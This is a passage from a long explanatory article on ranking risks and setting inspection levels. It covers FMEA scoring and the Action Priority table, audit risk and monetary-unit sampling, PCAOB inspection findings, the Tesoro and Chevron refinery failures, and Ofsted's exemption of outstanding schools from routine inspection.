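The ratings are ordinal, which means that they give an order but no distances. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 4, but there is no reason to think it is two and a half times as bad. The ranking of parts therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. If the designers of the scale had labelled the top severity category 12 instead of 10, the bolt would score 96 and outrank the clip, even though the parts and the order of the categories would be the same. If they had instead skipped a number on the detection scale, so that the clip's category was 6 rather than 5, the clip would score 96 and outrank the bolt.

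FMEA scores can be far out of proportion to the quantities they represent. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) reports a hospital occurrence scale on which 5 means once every six months and 9 means once every three or four days. The second rate is about fifty times the first, but going from 5 to 9 raises the RPN by only 80%.

Shebl and colleagues also describe several earlier objections to the RPN by Bowles. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and some, such as 60 and 120, can each arise from 24 different sets of ratings. Equal changes in a rating also have unequal effects. Failures rated 3, 8, 8 and 8, 3, 8, with severity listed first, both score 192, but one more point of severity adds 64 to the score of the milder failure and only 24 to that of the more severe one. Bowles argued that people generally can't compare RPNs without some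 measure of cost to relate one scale to another. The break-even rule includes such a measure because it expresses both the loss and the review in dollars.

### The Action Priority table

The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American trade association, and the VDA, its German counterpart, used to publish separate FMEA manuals, so a supplier with customers in both countries often had to analyse the same part twice. In 2019 the two bodies issued a joint handbook, which replaced the RPN with a rating called Action Priority (AP). In slides on the change, AIAG and VDA (2019) illustrated the RPN's weakness with different combinations of ratings that all multiply to 80 and so get the same RPN.

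To assign an Action Priority of High, Medium or Low, the team looks up its three ratings in a table, with no arithmetic. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. According to *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities* (Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues, 2022), for a High the team must either improve the controls or document why the existing ones are adequate. The handbook recommends the same for a Medium, and for a Low it leaves further action to the team. It also recommends that management review any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 and a High or Medium priority.

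The team looks up the steering bolt by severity (9–10), then occurrence (4–5), then detection (2–4), and the table rates it High. The trim clip falls in the bands for severity 4–6, occurrence 4–5 and detection 5–6, which the table rates Low. The two failures therefore get different ratings even though they have the same RPN. The table can also rank a failure with a lower RPN above one with a higher RPN, as the last two rows below show.

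| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose steering bolt (illustrative) | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 | High |
| Loose trim clip (illustrative) | 4 | 4 | 5 | 80 | Low |
| Equally dangerous but rarer fault | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 | Low |
| Lowest RPN that gets a High | 9 | 6 | 1 | 54 | High |
| Highest RPN that gets a Low | 3 | 7 | 10 | 210 | Low |

Barsalou used 10,000 simulated sets of ratings to test whether the change would save work. If companies acted on every RPN of 100 or more, 5,141 of the sets would need action. Only 3,199 were rated High, 38% fewer. But roughly 5,300 were rated High or Medium, so the saving disappears if a company also acts on the Mediums. Every rating from 1 to 10 was equally common in the simulation, which is unlikely in a real factory. Barsalou used the cut-off of 100 only for the comparison and advises against any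 fixed threshold in practice, though some customers impose one.

The table has a weakness too, because a small change in one rating can greatly change a failure's priority. If the team rated the steering bolt's occurrence as 3 instead of 4, its RPN would fall from 80 to 60, but its Action Priority would drop straight from High to Low.

Action Priority can also be Low when another check would be worth its cost. Suppose one steering joint in 100,000 is defective, existing controls catch 90% of the defects, and each one missed costs $10 million. The remaining expected loss is $10 a car. A second check that costs $5 a car and catches 80% of the remaining defects would reduce that loss by $8. The factory should add the check under the break-even rule, but the table rates the failure mode Low for a severity of 10, an occurrence of 3 and a detection rating of 2 to 4. According to Barsalou, Action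 Priority ranks actions and does not measure the level of risk.

### From the ranking to the inspection plan

Some features of a part need extra care because of what happens if they are wrong. Car makers call these special characteristics and mark them in the FMEA. They may affect safety, or whether the part fits and works. The tightness of the steering bolt would be an example.

The results of a process FMEA then go into the control plan, the factory's working list of checks. SAE International's FMEA standard, *J1739* (2021), covers this link. For each step, the plan lists the feature to check, how to measure it, how many parts to check and how often, and what to do if one fails. Under the military standard, analysts also use the FMEA to choose inspection points, and if designers can't remove a Category I or II failure, the analysts have to describe the inspections that would reveal it.

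Inspectors commonly sort defects into three classes. A critical defect could injure someone, a major defect would probably stop the product from working, and a minor defect is a blemish or nuisance. Each class has its own accepted defect level. The table uses the break-even rate c/(dL) from the first section to show why these levels need to be so far apart. Its figures are illustrative and assume a check costs $0.50 and catches 90% of defects.

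| Class of defect | Loss from one escape (illustrative) | Break-even defect rate | Sensible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | $10 | 5.6% | Sample, and inspect every part only if the rate appears to exceed about 5% |
| Major | $200 | 0.28% | Sample, and inspect every part if the rate appears to exceed about 0.3% |
| Critical | $1,000,000 | 0.00006%, or one part in 1.8 million | Inspect every part, or make the defect impossible |

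The accepted level for critical defects is normally zero, and no practical sample could show that a process makes fewer than one bad part in 1.8 million. Critical features are therefore usually checked on every part. At a 90% catch rate, however, one loose bolt in ten still gets through. A tool that keeps a car from moving on until the bolt is tight would be better than an inspector. For the other classes, Baudin warned that the accepted level does not limit the defects that the customer receives.

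Using the RPN to set inspection rates is also a problem because the detection rating already reflects current inspections. The steering bolt gets a 2 for detection only because the factory checks every bolt. If a manager saw the modest RPN of 80 and dropped the check, the detection rating could rise to 10 and the RPN to 400. Action Priority has the same problem. A failure rated 10, 3, 2 is Low, but without its inspection it could become 10, 3, 10, which is High. A Low rating means the team doesn't have to add anything further, but it doesn't justify removing an existing check. To decide whether to keep an inspection, the company should rate the failure as if the inspection did not exist, and then estimate how much loss the inspection prevents.

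### When two teams analyse the same process

Ranking failure modes this way assumes that the ratings are meaningful and that another competent team would give similar ones. Shebl and colleagues tested this in 2009, and Westgard QC's *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* brought their study to the attention of laboratory staff. They recruited two multidisciplinary teams from two hospitals in the same English NHS trust. Each team analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics whose blood levels staff have to monitor.

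Both teams divided the process into the same five steps, from starting the drug to stopping or continuing it. Each team then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams also gave markedly different scores for severity, detectability and RPN, so they would have worked on different problems first.

The small overlap can be used to estimate roughly how many failures both teams missed. Each team found 17 of the other's 50 failures, or about a third. If each team also found that share of all the failures that exist, there are about 147 in total. Together the teams listed 83, which leaves about 64 that neither thought of. This estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to think of. If both teams tended to list the obvious ones, the true number missed is probably higher.

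Both teams missed omitted doses, the most common kind of incident in the hospitals' incident reports. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) compared the teams' lists with 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years. Nine were of types that neither team had identified, and seven of those were omitted doses. One of three consultants who reviewed the analysis also noticed that it left out checking for allergies.

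The scores did not match the incident reports either. Most of the teams' severity scores were between 5 and 7, but the reports recorded no harm or minor harm. The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who filed the reports mostly expected them to recur about once a year. This part of the evidence is weaker, and it doesn't show which source is wrong. Staff don't report every incident, so the true rates may be closer to the teams' estimates. The reports also record the harm that occurred, while an FMEA team tries to imagine the harm that could occur.

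In her doctoral thesis, *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) concluded that teams can map a process reliably but can't reliably identify or score its failures. In interviews she analysed, healthcare staff around the UK who had used FMEA said it was useful for finding possible failures but very subjective.

Even within one team, the ranking depends on how members combine their opinions. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, compared scoring procedures and found that different procedures could rank the same failures differently. Individual members' scores also varied considerably.

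These are small studies. Shebl and colleagues invited 70 people, of whom only 14 took part, and their study covered one trust and one topic. Car engineers may agree more closely, since they can draw on detailed rating tables and records of defects in similar parts. But these mostly help with scoring, because a team has to think of a failure before it can look it up.

### The value of the discussion

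Supporters of FMEA reply that the discussion matters more than the number. Ashley and Armitage recommend that a team agree on its scores through discussion, because members then hear why their colleagues see a risk differently and may learn things they would not learn from averaging. Shebl and colleagues criticize FMEA but also consider it a good way for people from different professions to understand a shared process.

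The reply is plausible, because a nurse may know that a blood sample often arrives late and a pharmacist may know what happens when it does. But the discussion takes a lot of staff time. *A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care* (Ashley, Armitage and Neary, 2010) suggests allowing 10 to 15 hours of meetings for a first analysis of a narrow topic. For a team of seven, the average size in the study of the two hospitals, that is 70 to 105 hours in total. Evidence that teams value the discussion also does not show that it makes patients or customers safer.

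This defence is much weaker when people use the ranking to set inspection rates. Two teams can produce different rankings and both improve their process, because each fixes real problems. But an inspection rate has to come from one ranking, and if another team would have ranked the failures differently, the rate depends on who was on the team. For the steering bolt, a one-point disagreement on occurrence could decide whether the factory must justify its controls or may leave them as they are.

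Some of the disagreement is avoidable. Once production starts, the factory can replace its occurrence ratings with measured defect rates and test its detection ratings by planting known bad parts and counting how many the inspectors find. Severity is harder to measure because the worst outcomes are rare. Raters may agree more often on a plain question, such as whether the failure could injure someone, than on a choice between 7 and 8, although the hospital studies did not test this. When people disagree about a possible injury, it is safer to keep the higher rating until there is evidence for the lower one.

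Better scoring can't help with failures missing from the list. The hospital teams did not score omitted doses, so an inspection plan based on their work would have had no check for them. Staff had already reported seven such incidents, and a team that read the incident reports before its first meeting would have found them.

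## Sizing audit samples by risk

A factory can use an FMEA to identify which features need checking, but the ratings don't specify how many parts to check. Financial auditors have a formula that turns a judgement about risk into a sample size. An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to matter to investors. A big company may record millions of transactions a year, so its auditors examine only a small share of them.

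### The audit risk model

In auditing, "risk" means a probability. The size of the possible loss enters separately, through the amount of error that the auditor can tolerate. The audit risk model is

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Inherent risk is the chance that an account would contain a material misstatement if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls, such as a second signature on large payments, fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss it. The product of these three risks is the chance that a material misstatement occurs and neither the controls nor the auditor catches it.

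The auditor decides how much audit risk is acceptable, assesses the inherent and control risks, and solves for detection risk. Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%, puts inherent risk at 100%, and thinks the controls would miss half of all material misstatements. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05/(1 × 0.5), or 10%. If the controls were worthless, detection risk could be no more than 5%, and the auditor would need a larger sample.

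The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board regulates the auditors of US-listed companies. An appendix to its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, splits detection risk into two factors because auditors have two main kinds of test. In analytical procedures, they look for figures that are out of line, such as sales that rose while deliveries fell. In tests of details, they compare individual entries with invoices, contracts or other evidence. If the controls would miss 50% of misstatements and the analytical procedures 30%, the tests of details can miss up to 0.05/(0.5 × 0.3), or 33%, while keeping the overall risk at 5%. If the controls and analytical procedures would each miss only 10%, a misstatement has a 1% chance of getting past both, and the auditor may not need a test of details.

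Under AS 2315, the auditor examines every item that should not be left to sampling, such as one whose misstatement alone could exceed the tolerable amount. The auditor then samples the remaining items that need testing.

These rules took effect in 1983, and few changes are planned. An amendment to one paragraph of AS 2315, on mistakes that don't come from sampling, takes effect on December 15, 2026. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists no project on sampling. Many other countries use standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose sampling standard is ISA 530. In August, IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to its standards on responding to risk, audit evidence and analytical procedures, but not to ISA 530. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the last quarter of 2027 for the final versions.

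### Selecting dollars instead of invoices

Suppose a company's books show customers owing it $20 million. The auditor sets the tolerable misstatement at $600,000. This is the largest error the balance could contain without making the financial statements as a whole materially wrong when combined with errors elsewhere. The auditor expects to find no errors.

In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor samples individual dollars, each with the same chance of selection. In an example from Dummies, the publisher of beginners' guides, a $40 transaction counts as 40 sampling units. The auditor examines the whole invoice that contains each selected dollar.

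Let B be the book value of the account, M the tolerable misstatement and n the number of dollars selected. If M of the B dollars are false, the chance that the auditor selects none of them is

(1 − M/B)^n ≈ e^(−nM/B).

Setting this equal to the permitted detection risk, D, gives

n = −ln(D) × B/M.

At a detection risk of 5%, −ln(D) is about 3.0. Here B/M is 33.3, so the auditor needs 100 selections, one for every $200,000. The auditor picks a random dollar from the first $200,000 and then every 200,000th dollar after it. An invoice for $200,000 or more can't fall between two selections, so the auditor always examines it. A $20,000 invoice has a 10% chance of selection, and a $1,000 invoice has a 0.5% chance.

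The next table shows how the sample shrinks as the auditor places more trust in the company's controls. It assumes an audit risk of 5%, an inherent risk of 100% and no help from analytical procedures.

| Control risk (illustrative) | Permitted detection risk | Factor, −ln(D) | Interval | Selections | Chance of examining a $20,000 invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 3.0 | $200,000 | 100 | 10% |
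| 50% | 10% | 2.3 | $261,000 | 77 | 7.7% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.69 | $866,000 | 24 | 2.3% |

The sample size is more sensitive to the tolerable misstatement than to the detection risk. Halving the tolerable misstatement to $300,000 would double the number of selections at every level of control risk, whereas halving the detection risk from 10% to 5% adds only 23. The size of the account matters only in relation to the tolerable misstatement, so a $200 million account with a tolerable misstatement of $6 million would also need 100 selections.

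An auditor can also choose a sample size that guarantees every large item is selected. In a quiz from the textbook publisher McGraw Hill, an account of $2.25 million has ten items of $75,000 or more. To be certain of selecting all ten, the auditor needs a sampling interval of $75,000 or less, which means at least 30 selections.

To see what the method gains over picking invoices at random, suppose the $20 million consists of the invoices in the table below. The 100 selected dollars fall in about 85 different invoices, because each $500,000 invoice contains two or three of them. The last column shows how 85 invoices chosen at random would be spread on average.

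| Invoice amount (illustrative) | Number of invoices | Examined with monetary-unit sampling | Examined in a random sample of 85 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.15 |
| $20,000 | 500 | 50 | 7.7 |
| $1,000 | 5,000 | 25 | 77 |

The monetary-unit sample covers about $6 million of the balance, compared with about $300,000 for a random sample of the same number of invoices. If 30 of the $20,000 invoices were fictitious, the account would be overstated by $600,000. The random sample would miss all 30 about 63% of the time, and the monetary-unit sample about 4% of the time.

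The random sample does better if the same $600,000 consists of 600 fictitious $1,000 invoices. It would almost certainly include some of them, while the monetary-unit sample would still miss them all about 5% of the time. Monetary-unit sampling is therefore worse at finding small, common errors, but it keeps detection risk at 5% or below however the false dollars are spread across invoices.

This works only for amounts the company has overstated. If a clerk enters a $100,000 invoice as $1,000, its chance of selection falls from 50% to 0.5%. An invoice that nobody recorded has no chance at all, like the omitted doses that the hospital teams left off their lists. The PCAOB therefore advises auditors looking for omitted sales to sample from shipping documents instead.

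If all 100 selections are correct, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the account is overstated by no more than $600,000. This plan allows for no errors. If one of the $20,000 invoices should have been $15,000, it is overstated by 25%. Because the invoice represents an interval of $200,000, the auditor projects an error of 25% of that, or $50,000. The upper limit on the overstatement then rises above $600,000, so the auditor has to do more work before accepting the balance.

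### What a clean sample can rule out

The same reasoning applies to items that are simply right or wrong, such as payments with or without a required approval. If a share p of the items is defective, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all good is (1 − p)^n. To keep that chance down to α, the auditor needs a clean sample of

n = ln(α)/ln(1 − p).

When p and α are both 5%, n is 59. This agrees with a PCAOB example in which an auditor finds no deviations in 60 items and concludes that the risk of a deviation rate above 5% is acceptably low. If the auditor finds two or more deviations, they may conclude that the risk is too high.

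For a small defect rate p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and −ln(0.05) is close to 3. These approximations give the rule of three: if a sample of n items contains no defects, the 95% upper bound on the defect rate is about 3/n. The true rate may be far lower, or zero.

| Defect rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean items needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
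| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

The last row assumes that the reviewer notices every defect. If the reviewer catches only 80% of them, the sample would need about 375,000 items. As with Deming's rule, the process must also stay in statistical control throughout.

A tier is a class of items that all get the same depth of review. To justify leaving a tier unreviewed on cost grounds, an organisation has to show that the tier's defect rate is below the break-even rate from the first section, c/(dL). Reviewers find only a share d of the defects, so if they find none in a sample of n items, the upper bound on the tier's defect rate is 3/(nd). This bound equals the break-even rate when n = 3L/c. Each review costs c, so the whole sample costs 3L, about three times the loss from a single escaped defect, whatever the catch rate and the cost of a review.

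At an illustrative $5 per review, clearing a tier where an escaped defect costs $500 takes 300 clean items and $1,500. That could be good value if the tier handles thousands of items a month. If an escape costs $50,000, clearing the tier takes 30,000 clean items and $150,000. At $10 million an escape, it takes 6 million items and $30 million, and an organisation that produced 100,000 such items a year would have to review every one for sixty years before it could stop. Sampling therefore can't clear a tier where one defect is ruinous, so the organisation has to review every item or prevent the defect another way.

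### Judgements treated as measurements

The sample sizes of 100, 77 and 24 are less exact than they look, because they depend on an auditor's opinion of the controls. The PCAOB cautions that the risk model is not meant to be a mathematical formula that covers every factor. It says an auditor who uses the model to plan a sample is putting numbers on personal judgement.

An auditor who puts control risk at 10% makes 24 selections and accepts a 50% chance of missing a $600,000 misstatement. If the controls don't work at all, the audit risk is 50%, ten times the intended level. The sample is also too small to reliably reveal that the auditor misjudged the controls, because half the time it will contain no errors.

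In their 2025 reviews of audit firms, PCAOB inspectors found two samples whose sizes depended on controls the auditor had not adequately tested. PCAOB (2026) describes an audit in which BDO relied on a financial company's review of its own loan data without testing the part that addressed the accuracy of certain data. BDO had sized its loan sample on the assumption that this control worked, so the inspectors judged the sample too small. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes a similar error in an audit of a consumer-goods company. Deloitte relied on controls when it decided how much revenue to test, but it did not identify and test any controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record some of that revenue.

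The appendix to AS 2315 also assumes that auditors almost never miss an error in a document they examine. If they caught only 80% of those errors, the 100-item sample would miss a $600,000 misstatement about 9% of the time instead of 5%. Elsewhere in the standard, the PCAOB acknowledges that an auditor can examine every item and still fail to detect a material misstatement, but it expects planning, supervision and quality control to make this risk negligible.

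Multiplying the risks is safe only if the auditor assesses each one assuming that the earlier defences have failed. Controls that stop most honest mistakes may do nothing against a finance director who invents sales, overrides the controls and gives the auditor forged contracts. An auditor who judges the controls by how well they catch routine errors will underestimate the chance of missing the fraud.

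Audit risk in this model is the chance that an account is materially misstated and the auditor misses it. People can also easily confuse this with the chance that an approved account is wrong. Suppose that 50 of 100 similar accounts still contain a material misstatement after the companies' controls have been applied. With a detection risk of 10%, the auditor misses the misstatement in five of the 100 accounts, so audit risk is 5%. But if the auditor also approves the 50 sound accounts, five of the 55 approved accounts are wrong, or 9%.

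HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a guide to audit software, can cause the same confusion. Its example conclusion gives a 95% probability that the misstatement is no more than $28,702.70, just below the tolerable $29,000. But a sample alone can only show that a result this clean would be unlikely if the misstatement were larger. To say how likely this account is to be wrong, the auditor also needs an estimate of how often such accounts are wrong.

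### Small errors that add up

An error that is harmless in one account can be material when similar errors occur in several. Suppose errors totalling $1 million would matter to investors, and a company has five $20 million accounts, each overstated by $250,000. The total error is $1.25 million, even though the error in each account is well below the $600,000 tolerable misstatement for that account.

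If the auditor makes 100 selections in each of the five accounts, the chance of missing the error in a given account is about 29%, and the chance of missing it in all five is about 0.2%. The auditor will almost certainly find at least one of the errors, but may dismiss each one found as too small to matter.

The PCAOB requires auditors to project the errors they find in a sample to all the items it represents. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000, which project to $60,000. Counting only the $3,000 would understate the likely error. Auditors must then consider the projected errors from every sample together, along with any errors they found in other ways.

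The tolerable amounts for the five accounts add up to $3 million, three times the error that would matter to investors. This can be acceptable because errors seldom reach the limit in every account at once, and some may cancel out. But it makes it essential for auditors to add up the errors they find across all the accounts. They can leave "clearly trivial" errors out of that total, so a high threshold for "trivial" would exclude many errors. PCAOB staff plan guidance on where to set that threshold.

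### What recent inspections found about audit testing

The PCAOB inspects audit firms by reviewing parts of selected audits. Its main measure is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence to support the opinion. Ho and Flook (2026) report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that this rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025 at the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Over the same years, it fell from 86% to 60% to 34% at BDO and from 54% to 48% to 33% at Grant Thornton.

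Small samples were a minor part of the problem. In BDO's ten deficient audits in 2025, inspectors cited the sampling standard once, compared with four times in 2024 and eleven in 2023. Five of the ten audits had insufficient testing of an estimate, and five had insufficient testing of data or reports that the auditor relied on. A larger sample would not have solved either problem, because testing more entries against an unreliable report does not make the results reliable.

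Audits of brokerage firms had a much higher failure rate. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% in 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) reports that inspectors reviewed 103 audits and lists revenue among the areas with the most deficiencies, generally because auditors had not sufficiently tested its accuracy.

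A deficient audit does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts are wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) reports one restatement among the 312 audits that inspectors reviewed at the six largest firms in 2025. The center represents the audit profession, but the PCAOB's own reports make a similar distinction. They also note that inspectors have no direct access to a company's books or managers and often can't tell whether the accounts are wrong, so the low number of restatements offers limited reassurance.

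The recent improvement may not all be real. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calculates that chance alone would produce a fall as large as the one in the Big Four's rate from 2024 to 2025 about once in 14,000 times. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have fallen to between 14% and 17%. The post suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient after the government replaced most of its board and cut its budget and staff, but calls this speculation. EY credits its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The calculation makes luck very unlikely, but a more lenient regulator and better audits would both lower the rate, and the published results can't separate the two effects.

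The deficiency rates also don't represent all of a firm's audits, because inspectors mostly review audits they expect to be risky. They pick a smaller number at random and a few to study particular topics. The PCAOB's reports on BDO and Deloitte give enough detail to compare the audits chosen for risk with the rest.

| Firm and year | Deficient audits among those chosen for risk | Deficient audits among the rest |
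|---|---|---|
| BDO, 2023 | 19 of 22 (86%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| BDO, 2024 | 17 of 22 (77%) | 1 of 8 (13%) |
| BDO, 2025 | 8 of 22 (36%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Deloitte, 2023 | 9 of 42 (21%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Deloitte, 2024 | 9 of 48 (19%) | 0 of 15 (0%) |
| Deloitte, 2025 | 3 of 48 (6%) | 0 of 16 (0%) |

Over the three years, 67% of the BDO audits chosen for risk were deficient, compared with 41% of the others. At Deloitte, the rates were 15% and 7%. The inspectors' ranking seems to have had some value, although the numbers outside the high-risk group are small. In 2023, the ranking made no difference at either firm. If the PCAOB had inspected only the audits it considered risky, it would have missed nine deficient audits at BDO and three at Deloitte, and it could not have known that its ranking had failed that year.

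## Watching the items ranked low

If an organisation inspects only the items it ranks high, which the PCAOB does not do, it may leave an item wrongly ranked low for years. Someone may have ranked the item using bad data, or grouped an unsound item with sound ones. A rank can also be right at first and become wrong once inspections stop.

### The Tesoro heat exchanger

On April 2, 2010, a heat exchanger burst at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, releasing hydrogen and naphtha, a flammable liquid, at more than 500°F. The explosion and fire killed seven workers. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB, 2014) traced the rupture to high-temperature hydrogen attack, in which hot hydrogen under pressure cracks carbon steel.

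Engineers judge this danger with the Nelson curve, a line on an API chart of temperature against hydrogen partial pressure (the part of the total pressure that comes from hydrogen). Steel operating below the line was supposed to be safe. Corrosion specialists reviewed the refinery's equipment in 1990, 1999, 2003 and 2008 and never identified a danger of hydrogen attack in this exchanger. The RP 581 calculation also gives a result of "Low Susceptibility" when it uses the design temperatures and pressures. As a result, nobody inspected the exchanger for hydrogen attack.

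The exchanger had no instruments to measure its temperature, which rose as deposits built up inside, so the reviewers relied mainly on design figures. In 2008, the refinery's engineers supplied figures even milder than the design, with a hydrogen partial pressure of 240 pounds per square inch instead of 291. Every review also wrongly recorded that the whole shell was lined with stainless steel, which resists hydrogen attack. Only the hottest of the four sections had this lining.

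The refinery's procedure required accurate measurements only for equipment within 25°F or 25 pounds per square inch of the curve. But without measurements, nobody could know whether the exchanger was that close. CSB modelled the operating conditions and estimated that the hottest section had at times run above the curve. If Tesoro had known this, its own rules would have required an inspection.

Better measurements would not have fully corrected the ranking, because the curve was wrong too. The section that burst was cooler and had no lining, and its modeled conditions fall below the curve. API had based the curve on past failures, using operating conditions that companies reported themselves and often defined poorly. CSB learned of at least eight recent refinery incidents in which hydrogen attack reportedly occurred below the curve. CSB's *Preventive Maintenance* page adds that an earlier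 version of the chart lacked several data points from such failures.

The refinery had also underestimated the consequence. In 1996, a hazard analysis team rated it "Low to Medium", which meant some injuries and up to $2 million of property damage. The refinery's analysts also assumed that corrosion leaks were not credible in equipment covered by the inspection programme. They counted that programme as a safeguard against hydrogen attack, although no inspector had checked this exchanger for it.

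*The Pitfalls of Risk Based Inspection* (Clarke, 2016), which gives the view of the insurer Zurich, blames a narrow inspection programme and an unwillingness to investigate equipment that seemed low risk. The CSB puts more weight on the choice of steel. The cracks can be microscopic and confined to small areas, few inspectors have the skill to find them, and an inspection can reveal them only after the damage has begun. Because inspections catch so few of these cracks, a clean result might only have reassured people. High-chromium steel would have protected the workers even if the ranking was wrong.

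### The Chevron pipe

The pipe that ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, on August 6, 2012, belonged to a line that Chevron's specialists considered dangerous. CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) describes how company metallurgists recommended in 2009 that inspectors measure every component of such lines. The conditions in this line gave it the highest priority, but the refinery never carried out the full inspection and used readings from part of the line to judge the rest.

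Sulphur compounds in hot crude oil react with steel and thin the pipe wall. Carbon steel with less than 0.10% silicon can corrode up to 16 times faster than steel with more, and the specification for this pipe set no minimum silicon content. After the accident, investigators took 12 samples from the line and an adjoining one and found silicon levels from 0.01% to 0.2%, with half the samples below 0.10%. The 52-inch piece that burst contained 0.01%. The elbow immediately upstream contained 0.16% and had thinned considerably less, so a thickness reading there would not have shown how thin the piece next to it had become.

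Clarke notes that several earlier tests had shown damage elsewhere in that section of pipe. According to CSB, the group that planned the refinery's maintenance shutdowns rejected recommendations to inspect every component or replace the pipe. When the pipe burst, a cloud of vapour engulfed 19 employees and then caught fire. All 19 survived, but about 15,000 people from nearby communities sought medical treatment in the following weeks.

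Suppose a line has 40 components, one of which is dangerously thin. If inspectors measure ten at random, they miss the thin one 75% of the time. But if half of the components are low in silicon, the ten will almost certainly include both kinds, and after enough years in service their thicknesses will differ noticeably. Inspectors can therefore learn from a small sample that a class is mixed, even if they miss the thinnest component. The engineers should then stop using one component's reading to stand for another's, and measure every component.

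### Schools exempt from inspection

Ofsted inspects schools in England, and until September 2024 it gave each one an overall grade of outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. From 2012 to 2020, the government exempted outstanding primary and secondary schools from routine inspection. Ofsted could still visit if a school changed significantly, or if complaints, performance data or staffing data raised concerns.

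Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) reports that 43% of the 3,400 exempt schools had gone at least ten years without a graded inspection by the end of the exemption. In 2021/22, the first full year of renewed inspections, Ofsted graded 371 of the exempt schools. Only 17% kept the top grade, while 62% dropped to good and 21% fell below good. Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024) reports that 30% kept the top grade over the three years to August 2024.

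Ofsted had chosen the schools that had waited longest for inspection, on average more than 13 years, so they were not typical. Their results are not enough to conclude that most of them got worse because nobody was checking them. The share of outstanding schools of all types that kept the grade rose from 16% in 2021/22 to 21% and then 39%, as Ofsted moved on to schools that had been inspected more recently.

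Selection may not explain the whole rise. Schools previously graded good had no exemption, but their results also improved over the same period. The share that fell below good at a graded inspection went from 39% to 25% and then 22%. Schools may have been recovering from the pandemic, or inspectors may have become more generous. *More 'outstanding' schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* (Whittaker) reports that heads who lost the grade in the first year complain that they were at an unfair disadvantage.

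Ofsted had also changed its criteria, introducing a framework in 2019 that put more emphasis on the curriculum. Its education director, Chris Russell, said that a school could have improved since its last inspection and still lose the top grade, because that grade was now so demanding. Carr's *Downgraded ‘outstanding’ schools may have actually improved, says Ofsted director* also quotes the chief inspector's suggestion that one school in ten might be a more realistic share for the top grade than the one in five that held it at the time. In Tes' *Ofsted accused of moving goalposts on ‘outstanding’ schools*, Stephen Rollett, a specialist at a school leaders' union, argues that many downgrades may reflect the new framework. The chief inspector denied having a quota.

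But high rates of downgrading began before the 2019 framework. Whittaker reports in *Twofold rise in secondaries losing outstanding rating under Ofsted clampdown* that 86% of the outstanding primaries and 75% of the outstanding secondaries inspected in 2018–19 lost the grade. For secondaries, the figure was 38% a year earlier. Teaching can't have deteriorated that much in a year, so Ofsted must have picked weaker schools, judged them more harshly, or both.

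Comparing schools within one year removes most of the effect of changing criteria. Ofsted makes some shorter visits that don't change a school's grade. On these visits in 2023/24, inspectors doubted that the school would keep its grade at 38% of previously exempt outstanding schools, compared with 26% of outstanding schools that had never been exempt, such as nursery and special schools. The 12-percentage-point gap is some evidence that the exemption did harm. But the two groups contain different types of school, and most of the previously exempt schools that got these visits had been inspected since 2015, so the comparison provides little evidence about schools that had waited 13 years.

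A tougher top grade less easily explains why some schools fell below good. Among previously exempt primaries inspected in 2021/22, 21% were below good, about twice the share of all primaries at their latest inspection. For secondaries, the shares were 21% of those previously exempt and 20% of all schools. Even a large fall may not mean that a school declined recently. About a fifth of the exempt schools had their last graded inspection under a lighter scheme that ran from 2006 to 2009, and some of them may never have deserved the top grade.

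Russell (2021) acknowledges in *Back into a routine* that nobody can tell when any decline happened, and that some schools may have declined years earlier and since improved. Of the 3,900 schools that were outstanding when the exemption began, about 1,900 lost the grade during it, usually after a risk assessment led to an inspection, so Russell exaggerates in calling the grade a "one-way valve" that schools almost never lost.

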